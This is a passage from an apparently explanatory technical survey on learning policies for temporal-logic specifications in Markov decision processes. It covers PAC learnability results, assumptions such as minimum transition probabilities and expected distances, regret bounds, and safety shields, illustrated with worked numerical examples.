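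Runs that stay in the loop forever have probability 0, and every other run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches region h. Every policy therefore satisfies the formula with the same probability as "eventually h", so the lower bound also applies to the formula. If the repeated pattern violates the formula, as with F *h*, region h instead gets the labels of the switch and region q continues the pattern.

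It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. In a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, a cycle is accepting if the automaton accepts a run that repeats it forever, and rejecting otherwise. If no reachable accepting cycle has a path to a rejecting one, the automaton is certain to accept any run that reaches an accepting cycle. A finite run can then establish that the formula holds, so the formula is a guarantee formula in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy.

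If a formula is not in the guarantee class, its automaton has an accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The accepting cycle provides the repeated pattern of an uncommittable word, and the path and the rejecting cycle provide the switch. The same argument, with accepting and rejecting swapped, applies to formulas that are not safety formulas. Finitary formulas are those in both classes, so every other formula has at least one kind of uncommittable word.

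Alur and colleagues proved a weaker theorem at about the same time, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications as a whole. This shows that at least one safety formula is not learnable, whereas Yang and colleagues determine whether each individual LTL formula is learnable.

Their proof also differs somewhat, because they count the bad policies the algorithm ever outputs and require that there be at most N. The agent starts in one room and can move to another. In one version of the environment, the first room is safe forever and the second has a tiny risk of disaster at each step. In the other version, the risk is in the first room instead. If the risk is small enough, the algorithm will probably see no disaster while it outputs its first 2N + 1 policies, so it cannot tell the versions apart. At most N of these policies may be bad in each version, so at least one must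 be good in both, but no such policy exists. Alur and colleagues conclude that average rewards have no PAC algorithm either, since a reward machine with average rewards can express safety.

### Why a deadline makes learning possible

The other half of the theorem is that every finitary formula is PAC-learnable. To see why, suppose that the agent in the twin environments has to reach h within 200 steps. If p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability 0.0002, so every policy is within ε = 0.1 of the best. The choice of action matters only if p is at least about 0.00053, and then exits are common enough for the agent to find. The coin-tossing learner needs about 3,060 samples to keep its failure probability below 0.1, whatever p is.

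For the general proof, Yang and colleagues translate the formula into a finite automaton that reaches a verdict within H steps, where H depends only on the formula. They combine it with the environment as in the product MDP and give a reward of 1 when the automaton first accepts. The expected total reward then equals the satisfaction probability, and no reward arrives after step H. An existing PAC algorithm for episodes of fixed length, called ORLC, can solve this problem. Up to constants and logarithms, it needs at most

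(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, where |S| counts the states of the product. No transition probability appears in this expression, nor in the rate that Steier gives for fixed-length episodes.

The bound can still be enormous. For example, the automaton for "a holds for 100 steps" has about 100 states, so its product with an environment of ten states and two actions has about 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the bound is then around 2 × 10¹⁵ samples. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. The theorem guarantees only that the bound is finite and that the learner can compute it.

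### Why discounted reward escapes

A discount factor has much the same effect as a deadline. Suppose that the agent in the twin environments receives a reward of 1 when it reaches h, with γ = 0.99. The value v of always taking the right action solves v = γ(p + (1 − p)v), so

v = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

For p = 10⁻⁶ this is about 0.0001. Always taking the wrong action is worth 0, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 may take either action. The choice matters only if p is above about 0.0011, and about 1,430 samples are enough for every p. With γ = 0.9999, that number rises to about 145,000. It grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so no fixed number of samples is enough for every γ below 1.

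This makes the discounted problem learnable but does not help with the original formula. When p is 10⁻⁶, the algorithm can satisfy a PAC guarantee for the reward and still choose the wrong action, which is certain to violate F *h*.

### Continuous objectives

Yang and colleagues (2023) turn this observation into a general condition. They treat an objective as a function that assigns a number to every infinite run. A discounted objective assigns the run's total discounted reward, and an LTL formula assigns 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 otherwise. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that the values of any two runs with the same first H steps differ by at most ε. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

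The proof cuts each run off after H steps and gives it the value of one chosen infinite continuation. If H is large enough, this changes each run's value by at most ε/2. The resulting problem has a fixed length, and ORLC can solve it if each state records the entire history so far. The number of histories is finite but may be very large. For the discounted version of F *h* with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is about 300 and the constructed problem has more than 10²³⁰ states. A practical algorithm would not store full histories, but the proof only has to show that some finite number of samples is enough.

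For LTL, the condition recovers the earlier theorem. Every run has value 0 or 1, so if ε is below 1, two runs with the same first H steps must have the same value. The first H steps therefore determine whether a run satisfies the formula, which is the definition of finitary.

A learner must also be able to find H. For this the paper uses computable objectives, where a program can approximate a run's value to any required accuracy after reading finitely many steps. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can work out its horizon. The paper applies this result to three objectives:

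- reward machines with a discount factor;
- the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, with both discount factors fixed below 1;
- geometric LTL, a variant of LTL in which each temporal operator expires with a set probability at every step.

In geometric LTL, the horizon grows quickly with the number of operators. If each operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, the paper's bound for ε = 0.1 gives a horizon of about 230 steps for one operator and about 23,000 for two.

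In the scheme of Hahn and colleagues, the agent may move to a rewarding sink after each accepting transition. The paper also states that the method covers this scheme, which is true only if the learner also discounts for delay. The original scheme does not do this. Without that discounting, the right action in the twin environments leads to the sink with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, however small p is, so the lower bound still applies even when the designer fixes the parameter ζ.

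Continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. The paper's counterexample is an objective that gives every run the value 1 except the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the stretches of a keep getting longer. This objective is not continuous, because a run can follow the sequence for any number of steps and then leave it. But a memoryless policy in a finite environment produces this sequence with probability 0, so the learner can return any memoryless policy without taking any samples.

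### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms need more samples when p is smaller. They ran the published methods of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues on F *h* in the twin-environment design, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each value of p and sample size, they repeated the training to estimate how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of the best. The full set of tests combined five ways of defining the reward with three learning algorithms, and they adjusted the settings so that all 15 combinations converged within 100,000 steps.

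The paper details the results for Bozkurt's two-discount scheme with Q-learning. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and the rise took more samples when p was smaller. The other combinations behaved similarly, as did a second test in which a robot had to cross a grid but often failed to move.

The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as p falls, but the theorem only requires it to grow in proportion to 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,610 at p = 0.001.

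These experiments could not prove the theorem, which also covers algorithms nobody has invented yet. They do illustrate the difference between eventually learning in each environment and learning within a fixed number of samples in all of them. The algorithms eventually learned in every environment tested, but the sample size that was enough for one value of p was too small for another. Someone training an agent in an unknown environment does not know which curve applies.

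### Do real environments have such rare transitions?

Every finite environment has a smallest non-zero transition probability, so one could object that the theorem depends on extreme cases that engineers never meet. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL have worked well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, call a known lower bound on the transition probabilities a "mild and standard" assumption.

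They also prove that without this assumption, sampling cannot even confirm that a given policy works. Suppose a fixed policy leads straight to the goal with probability ½ and otherwise to a waiting room, from which it exits to the goal with probability one in a million at each step. The policy reaches the goal with probability 1, but an algorithm needs at least 1.6 million samples to certify this with 90% confidence. As the exit probability shrinks, the number of samples needed grows without limit.

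The impossibility proof holds even though p is a fixed positive number in each pair of twin environments. The learner fails because it cannot rule out in advance that p is too small for its sample size to detect reliably. Suppose an engineer assumes that no transition is rarer than 0.001 and stops after 1,610 samples. If p is really 10⁻⁵, the samples will contain no exit about 98% of the time. The engineer would at least notice in the twin environments that nothing had happened, but would get no such warning in the four-state example, where a waiting room with an exit probability of 10⁻⁵ would look like one with no exit.

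Sampling cannot provide the missing lower bound either. After 10,000 attempts without an exit, an engineer can be 95% confident that the exit probability is below 0.0003. This upper bound is useful only if the task has a deadline. If the deadline is 200 steps, for example, the agent would leave the room in time with probability below 6%.

The lower bound therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the physics of a device or the code of a simulator whose probabilities are all multiples of 0.01. Palasamudram and colleagues consider such quantities typically unknown in reinforcement learning. The theorem concerns algorithms that have to work in every environment, so it doesn't apply when an engineer knows a lower bound. The resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the evidence for the bound.

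## What extra knowledge makes a finite-time guarantee possible?

A guarantee after finitely many samples becomes possible if the engineer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities or a limit on how long it takes to tell how a run will continue. An engineer who knows neither can still change the formula.

### No transition rarer than p_min

If an agent knows p_min, the test for traps described earlier becomes reliable. For example, if p_min is 0.001 and the waiting room has an exit, the agent will find it within 10,000 steps with probability above 99.99%.

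*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives an early PAC algorithm for F *goal* that relies on a known p_min. For each action, the learner keeps an upper bound, initially 1, and a lower bound, initially 0, on the best probability of reaching the goal after taking it. The learner repeatedly simulates a run, always taking an action with the highest upper bound, and then updates the bounds backwards along the run. Choosing actions this way saves work because the learner ignores any action whose upper bound has fallen below that of an alternative. The learner stops when the two bounds for the initial state are less than ε apart.

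Besides a lower bound on p_min, the learner needs upper bounds on the number of states and on the number of actions per state. These bounds need not be tight, so a cautious engineer can choose a very small lower bound on p_min, though the learner will then need more samples. Brázdil and colleagues also extend the method to LTL, but their experiments test only a version that knows the whole model. A later paper on the same framework, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), gives a PAC algorithm for unknown environments but deliberately leaves out experiments.

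Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published another algorithm in 2019 that needs only p_min. The user can stop it at any time and receive a policy with an error bound. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee, because the error bound can still be 1, which is true of any policy. There is also no formula for how long the user must wait for a useful bound. Palasamudram and colleagues later built their staged method on this algorithm.

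The wait can be long even when p_min is large. In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) show that, on runs that reach a target, the expected time to reach it is at most (1/p_min)^|S|. Some environments come close to this bound. The earlier task, which requires ten successes in a row, each with probability ½, has 11 states, so the bound is 2,048 steps, and the actual expected time is 2,046.

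### Learning which transitions exist

For formulas such as G F *charger*, the learner also has to find the accepting end components. If it knows p_min, it can find them by trying every action often enough to see every possible transition.

Voloshin and colleagues took this approach in 2022, with a learner that can sample any action in any state without travelling there. Majumdar and colleagues restate the 2022 paper's formula for how many samples the learner needs to rule out a transition it has never seen. With five states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,900 samples per state and action. A direct calculation shows that 66 are enough. There are at most 50 possible transitions, and the probability of missing any particular one 66 times is at most 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.001, so the probability of missing at least one of them is below 5%.

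A simulator may allow such sampling, but an engineer can't place a real robot in an arbitrary state. Majumdar and colleagues give a procedure that first learns a route to each state and then samples the actions there. They prove a bound on the number of steps this takes, but for the same five-state environment with δ = 0.1, the first term alone is about 4 × 10²⁷. The bound has to cover the case where the agent reaches some state with probability only p_min^|S|, or 10⁻⁵, on each attempt.

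### A known time until behaviour settles

If the engineer knows how long a run takes to show its long-term behaviour, the agent can stop each run after that time. Fu and Topcu proposed a PAC algorithm in 2014 that depends on such a time, which Yang and colleagues describe as the time until the MDP reaches a steady state. The algorithm also requires knowledge of which transitions are possible.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) remove the second requirement in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits each of its states again and again. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which the run visits every state of such a set at least twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic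 memoryless policies. In the four-state example with ε = 0.05, T is about 300 steps when the exit probability is 0.01 and about three million when it is one in a million.

Knowing T lets us estimate the probability that a fixed policy satisfies the formula. We run the policy for T steps and draw a graph of the transitions that occurred. With probability at least 1 − ε, the set of states in which this graph ends is the set in which the infinite run would stay, so we can tell whether the run satisfies the formula. With ε = 0.05, about 600 such runs give an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, with 90% confidence.

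The ω-PAC algorithm works on the product MDP. It counts a state–action pair as known after k tries. Until then, its model has the action lead straight to a state where the agent satisfies the formula forever. The algorithm computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps, updates the model and repeats. The optimism leads the agent to try actions it has not tried enough. The algorithm stops when the current policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

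Perez and colleagues prove that the final policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ ln(2|S||A|/δ) · (|S|T)² / 2ε².

The current policy is more than 9ε from optimal for at most |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

ω-PAC was tested on a small grid where a robot has to keep visiting two cells without entering a trap. The product has 12 states and four actions, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each state-action pair. The program took about 40 minutes and returned an optimal policy in every observed run, although the theorem only guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, far fewer tries per pair than the formula requires were usually enough.

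An engineer who knows p_min but not T can use another of their results:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

The smallest transition probability on the grid is 0.2, so this formula gives a T of about 22 billion instead of 19, and the required k would be around 10²⁶. In practice, a useful T has to come from experience with similar systems. Choosing one is hard because T has to cover bad policies as well as good ones. The charging robot reaches the charger in about ten steps if it creeps, but if it always dashes in the yard, it takes about 200 steps on average to fall. T therefore has to be several hundred steps, even though dashing is a bad policy.

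### A known time to the goal

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, use the expected conditional distance (ECD), which depends only on optimal policies. A policy's ECD is the average number of steps it takes to reach the goal, counting only the runs that reach it. An environment's ECD is the smallest ECD of any optimal policy. In the four-state example with an exit probability of 0.01, the environment's ECD is 101.

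(The two papers that use the ECD define it slightly differently. Svoboda and colleagues count a failed run as zero steps, while Asadi and colleagues average over successful runs only. For the charging robot creeping from the start, which succeeds 90% of the time, this gives 9 and 10 steps.)

A known ECD makes it possible to set a deadline for the task. If successful runs take L steps on average, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε of them take longer than L/ε steps. Asadi and colleagues use this to replace "reach the goal" with "reach the goal within 2(L + 1)/ε steps", which changes the highest achievable probability of success by at most ε/2. With L = 101 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 2,040 steps. The new formula is finitary, so it is PAC-learnable.

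The algorithm of Svoboda and colleagues takes a number ℓ as its limit on the ECD. It explores one state at a time, trying every action there many times. It stops exploring when the agent has only a small chance of reaching any unexplored state within 6ℓ/ε steps. Then it computes a policy from the estimated probabilities. The expected number of samples is at most of the order of

|S|⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶,

multiplied by logarithms. For the four-state example with ℓ = 101 and ε = 0.1, this is about 8 × 10¹⁵ before the logarithms and constants.

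Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. Svoboda and colleagues construct an environment in which the agent has to travel for about ℓ steps before it can choose between two actions, one leading to the goal and the other to a trap. Until it gets there, any policy it outputs is a guess about which action is right. If the agent outputs a policy after every step and ℓ is 1,002, then with probability at least 0.1 it outputs at least 400 bad policies, whatever algorithm it uses.

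Svoboda and colleagues argue that their guarantee makes no assumptions about the environment, because the user can choose ℓ freely. This is true, but the choice affects what is guaranteed. The algorithm finds a policy that is nearly as good as the best one with an ECD of at most ℓ. In the four-state example, no policy with an ECD of at most 10 reaches the goal with probability above 0.6, although waiting reaches it with probability 1. Choosing too small an ℓ therefore leaves the guarantee true but for an easier task, whereas a wrong p_min can make a guarantee false. The user can choose ℓ according to how long the agent may reasonably take.

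The ECD alone doesn't solve the problem for LTL in general. The method applies to other formulas once the learner knows the accepting end components, and to identify those, it must know which transitions are possible.

### Low regret while learning

The algorithms so far are designed to learn a good final policy. Majumdar and colleagues instead limit the total shortfall during learning. Their basic algorithm handles reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal without first entering a bad state. It requires p_min and the set of possible transitions. Each episode has three stages.

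First, the algorithm builds an interval model. For each state and action, it records how often each next state occurred and allows the true probabilities to differ from these frequencies by a total of at most

β = √(8|S| log(2|A|N/δ) / N),

where N is the number of tries. With five states, two actions and δ = 0.1, β is about 0.23 after 10,000 tries. With probability at least 1 − δ/3, the true environment stays within these margins in every episode.

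The algorithm then looks for the most favourable environment that the margins allow. For each action, it moves up to β/2 of probability from the least promising next states to the most promising one. It then computes the best policy for this environment. Either the policy does well and the regret is small, or it does badly and the agent is using actions whose margins are still wide, in which case the new data narrow them.

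Finally, the agent follows the policy until it reaches the goal or a deadline passes. If it enters a bad state, it returns to the start and continues the same episode. In episode k, the deadline is the number of steps after which the agent would have at most a 1/√k chance of not having reached the goal in the optimistic environment. Without a deadline, an agent with a poor policy could spend the rest of its training in one episode.

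In the proof, every episode that misses its deadline counts as a complete failure, with a regret of 1. If the optimistic environment were the true one, the expected number of such episodes would be at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K, which is less than 2√K. The errors in the estimated probabilities also add up to about √K, because β shrinks roughly like 1/√N. So the total regret is of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, and the average regret R(K)/K tends to zero.

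For a general LTL formula, the algorithm first learns which transitions are possible and combines the environment with a Rabin automaton. It then finds the product's maximal end components, which are those not contained in any larger end component. It treats the accepting ones as the goal and the others as states to avoid, which reduces the problem to a reach-avoid task.

The test for accepting components is too strict as printed, since it rejects any component that contains a state the automaton may visit only finitely often. Suppose the formula is F G a, and a robot can move freely between a room where a holds and one where it doesn't. Both rooms are in the same maximal end component, which fails the test, so the algorithm would treat both as bad. But the robot can satisfy the formula by staying where a holds. The usual remedy is to take each Rabin pair separately, remove the states that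 it allows only finitely often, and look for end components in what remains.

### How large the regret bound is

Majumdar and colleagues print an explicit bound on the regret of the reach-avoid algorithm, which holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Its largest term is

8|S| √(8|A|Kα log(2|A|Kα/δ)),

where α is the longest deadline in the first K episodes. They bound α by 3Λ log(2√K), rounded up, with

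Λ = |S| log(δ/6) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

With five states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, p_min^|S| is 10⁻⁵ and Λ is about two million. After 1.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, the bound on α is about 105 million steps. The largest term in the regret bound is about 1.53 × 10¹⁴ and the other terms add about 0.08 × 10¹⁴, so the bound on the average regret is close to 1.

Satisfaction probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no algorithm can have an average regret above 1, and the bound gives no information for the first 160 trillion episodes. Even in a very small environment, an engineer who used this bound to decide when to stop training would have to wait about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes for it to fall below 0.1.

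The algorithm itself learns much faster. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on grids where a robot must reach a target without touching a wall. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays put. On a 17-state grid, the average regret over ten runs dropped sharply within the first few episodes. On a five-state grid, the algorithm converged much faster than ω-PAC. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm using the margins from the start, whereas ω-PAC does not use its data on an action until it has tried that action k times.

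The grids are easy, though, because the robot never moves in a direction it did not choose, so any route that avoids the walls reaches the target with probability 1. The program was also given the possible transitions in advance, so the experiments did not include the demanding part of the LTL algorithm.

Majumdar and colleagues also compare the theoretical bounds of the two algorithms for grids of up to 16 by 16 cells. The bound for their algorithm is smaller, especially on the larger grids, but the two bounds measure different things. One is the number of episodes until the average regret is below 0.1, and the other is the number until fewer than 10% of the policies are bad.

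### The objection that bad policies can recur forever

Palasamudram and colleagues consider a regret guarantee significantly weaker than an asymptotic one because it allows infinitely many non-optimal policies. They are right, as the example of an agent that fails in every square-numbered episode showed. Someone who takes the policy from the latest episode could get a non-optimal one, no matter how long the agent has trained.

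The user can pick a policy at random from those used in the first K episodes instead of taking the latest one. If the average regret over those episodes is 0.01, the chosen policy falls short of the optimum by 0.01 on average, and at most 10% of the policies fall short by more than 0.1. This works at any K for which the user has a useful bound on the regret, but an asymptotic theorem doesn't provide such a bound for any specific K.

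Regret also measures the policies that the agent actually follows, which the asymptotic theorems do not. An agent with low average regret follows good policies in most episodes. This matters if the agent learns on the job. For someone who trains in a simulator and only uses the result, convergence of the final policy is more relevant. (Even low regret doesn't mean that the agent rarely fails, because regret only compares it with the best policy. If the best policy falls into a pit 10% of the time, those falls add no regret.)

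### Changing the formula

An engineer who knows neither p_min nor a time scale can choose a formula that is easier to learn, most simply by adding a deadline. Yang and colleagues point to specification languages that express long deadlines more briefly than LTL does.

LTL on finite traces, often written LTLf, applies to runs that end but does not limit their length. A run satisfies F *goal* if it reaches the goal after any finite number of steps, and Svoboda and colleagues note that LTLf tasks are in general reachability tasks. The impossibility theorem therefore still applies unless the designer fixes the episode length. It also matters who decides when a run ends, since an agent that can choose may satisfy G ¬*pit* by stopping at once.

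Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL in 2017. Its operators expire, so "always avoid the pit" means "avoid the pit until the operator expires". Discounted LTL instead gives later events less weight. Alur and colleagues proved PAC guarantees for a version of it in 2023. Perez and colleagues object that discounted versions differ significantly in meaning from ordinary LTL.

The formula G ¬*pit* shows the difference. Suppose a careful robot never falls, while a hasty one falls with probability 0.0001 at every step.

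| Version of "never fall into the pit" | Careful robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | 1 | 0 |
| Deadline of 200 steps | 1 | 0.98 |
| Geometric LTL, expiring with probability 0.01 per step | 1 | 0.99 |
| Discounting, where a fall at step t costs 0.99^t | 1 | 0.99 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, a learner may return either policy under any of the last three versions. But a hasty robot that takes one step per second has a 99.98% chance of falling within a day.

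A longer deadline or a slower expiry would distinguish these two robots, but it would still miss some smaller risk and would require more samples. If the robot only has to work for a fixed time, such as an eight-hour shift, a deadline of that length loses nothing and describes the task better than "always" does.

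## Can a specification be enforced while the agent is still learning?

The guarantees so far cover the policy the agent eventually learns or its average performance while learning, so the agent may still fall into the pit in its first episode. Preventing this requires stopping the agent from taking dangerous actions before it has learned that they are dangerous. A shield does this for safety formulas. The engineer computes the shield before training, and it then checks every step and blocks or replaces dangerous actions.

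### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues start from two automata. One tracks the safety formula and enters an error state when a run violates it. The other is an abstract model of the environment, which specifies what the shield may observe after each action but contains no probabilities. This model must be conservative, so it must allow everything the real environment can do, but it may also allow things that never happen.

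The engineer combines the two automata into a game between the agent and an opponent representing the environment. In each round, the opponent picks an observation that the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the formula's automaton ever enters its error state. The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can always avoid losing, whatever the opponent does. To find it, the engineer starts with all states except those where the agent has already lost, removes every state where each action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes.

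The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is not allowed.

### A robot on ice beside a pit

Suppose a robot works on sloping ice in four cells, numbered by their distance from a pit, with a wall behind cell 4. At each step the robot can move one cell away from the pit, stay put or move one cell closer. With probability 0.1 it slips and ends up one cell closer to the pit than its chosen move would have taken it. The ice is steeper in cell 1, where a slip leaves it two cells closer instead of one. The formula is G ¬*pit*.

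| Cell | Action | Result without a slip | Result with a slip | Does the shield allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | away | 2 | pit | no |
| 1 | hold | 1 | pit | no |
| 1 | closer | pit | pit | no |
| 2 | away | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | hold | 2 | 1 | no |
| 2 | closer | 1 | pit | no |
| 3 | away | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | hold | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | closer | 2 | 1 | no |
| 4 | away or hold | 4 | 3 | yes |
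| 4 | closer | 3 | 2 | yes |

The calculation does not depend on how likely a slip is. The first pass removes cell 1, because a slip there ends in the pit whatever the robot tries. The second pass removes nothing and leaves cells 2, 3 and 4 as the winning region, because a robot in any of them can always stay within them by moving away from the pit.

In cell 2, the robot may only move away from the pit. Staying there cannot drop it into the pit immediately, but a slip would take it to cell 1, and it might not get out again.

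Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which the shield must look further ahead. A water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second while the outflow is zero, so opening the valve may add 6 litres before the controller can close it. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

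### What the guarantee rests on

A shielded agent satisfies the formula at every step, including the first step of training. This doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, the reward or how much the agent has learned, and it is a certainty, not a high probability. It does require four things:

- The abstract model allows everything the environment can do. If a slip in cell 2 could also take the robot two cells closer, the robot could fall despite the shield.
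- The run starts in the winning region.
- The shield receives correct observations.
- The shield remains active for as long as the formula has to hold, including after training.

The charging robot from the earlier sections does not meet the second condition. Both of its actions at the start can end in the pit, so no shield can guarantee its safety from there. If it starts at the charger instead, a shield can keep it safe by blocking the dash in the yard.

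Noisy sensors can break the third condition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the uncertain readings to make the agent's policy safer, without classifying each action as simply safe or unsafe. This reduces the risk but no longer guarantees safety.

The first condition is easier to meet than knowing p_min. The learners in earlier sections had trouble because they could not tell a very rare transition from an impossible one. A shield avoids this problem by treating every transition the engineer cannot rule out as possible. Including impossible transitions never makes the shield unsafe, but it makes the shield block more actions. If the engineer could not rule out a fall while creeping in the yard, the shield would block creeping too, and the charging robot would have to rest there forever.

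Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks only the actions it has to, given its model. For every blocked action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which taking that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did later.

### When learning still converges

With a shield, the charging robot can explore the yard forever without eventually falling into the pit, because it only tries resting and creeping.

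The environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges under a shield, to the highest-reward policy the shield allows. The agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the shield needs only one state. If a post-posed shield replaces actions, its rule for choosing replacements must not change over time.

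The best policy the shield allows may not be the best safe policy. Suppose the ice in cell 1 is not actually steeper. The robot could then always escape from cell 1, so holding in cell 2 would be safe. A shield that assumes steep ice still forbids holding there, so the agent converges to a policy that never does it, however much reward it would bring. The agent also still converges only in the limit.

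In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. In one experiment, an agent learning to drive a simulated car around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing into walls at the end of training.

### Why blocking actions cannot enforce "eventually"

A shielded charging robot that rests in the yard forever is safe but violates G F *charger*. No single rest causes the violation, because the robot can always return to the charger afterwards. A shield that always allows resting therefore cannot prevent the violation, but forbidding rest altogether would rule out many harmless runs. Every liveness formula has this problem, because there is never a specific step at which the shield must intervene.

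In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) look for sets of allowed actions that enforce a whole formula, including its liveness part. Their permissive strategies may give the agent several actions to choose from, but every run they allow satisfies the formula. A permissive strategy must include all memoryless strategies that are certain to satisfy the formula, and a maximally permissive one must include those with memory too.

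Safety formulas always have a maximally permissive strategy, but F *goal* in general does not. In an example from the paper, an agent earns rewards in one state and must, at least once, visit another state where it earns nothing. It may postpone the visit by any finite number of steps. A finite-memory strategy that allowed every finite delay would also allow the agent to postpone the visit forever. No optimal strategy exists here, because leaving one step later always earns more, although Wen and colleagues write that an optimal strategy needs infinite memory.

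Wen and colleagues partly solve this problem by adding a counter. In their example, a robot on a three-by-three grid must avoid another robot and visit one of two corners infinitely often. The counter counts the moves since the last visit and must stay below a limit. This turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement, which has a maximally permissive strategy. The robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it is diagonal to the other robot, with a discount factor of 0.9, so its return cannot exceed 10.

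| Counter limit | Highest learned return | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|
| no counter, ordinary permissive strategy | 5.74 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 |

A higher limit gives the robot more freedom to collect rewards, but learning takes longer. Every limit excludes some runs that satisfy the original formula, because a run can satisfy it with ever longer gaps between visits.

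The robots on this grid never slip, but a charging robot that creeps in the yard may fail to reach the charger any number of times in a row. No shield can therefore guarantee a visit within a fixed number of steps. The engineer can instead limit the number of times the robot rests between visits, which is a safety requirement. Once the robot has used up its rests, it can only creep, so it reaches the charger with probability 1.

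### Shields that tolerate some risk

If every available action carries some risk, as at the start of the charging task, a shield that rules out all risk has nothing to offer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking to measure the risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

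risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows only those with the lowest risk.

In cell 1 of the icy slope, the safest action is to move away, which has a risk of 0.1. Holding in cell 2 leads to cell 1 with probability 0.1, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Moving closer from cell 3 has the same risk. A threshold of 0.01 allows both actions, whereas a threshold of 0.001 blocks them and leaves the same choices in cells 2, 3 and 4 as the original shield. At the start of the charging task, creeping has a risk of 0.1 and dashing has a risk of 0.2. Both risks exceed both thresholds, so the shield allows only creeping, the safer action.

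Computing these numbers requires the transition probabilities, which the original shield did not need. The threshold also does not limit the risk of the whole run. Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold", but their definition of risk assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current action. Suppose the robot on the ice holds its position whenever it is in cell 2. Each decision to do so carries a 1% chance of a fall, even though the shield makes the robot move away if it slips into cell 1. After 100 such decisions, the robot has fallen with probability 63%, and if it continues forever, it falls with probability 1.

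Pranger and Könighofer tested threshold shields in MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid environments. In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal beside lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tile's slope. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. The researchers trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and with no shield, and averaged five runs for each setting.

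With either threshold, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In another environment, an opponent tried to catch the agent. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent, but the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent, which earned little.

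The study used only five runs per setting, which is a small sample. Its shields also had a perfect model, because the software generates the model and the environment from the same description, so the results don't show how well a shield works when its model contains errors.

### Computing the shield during the run

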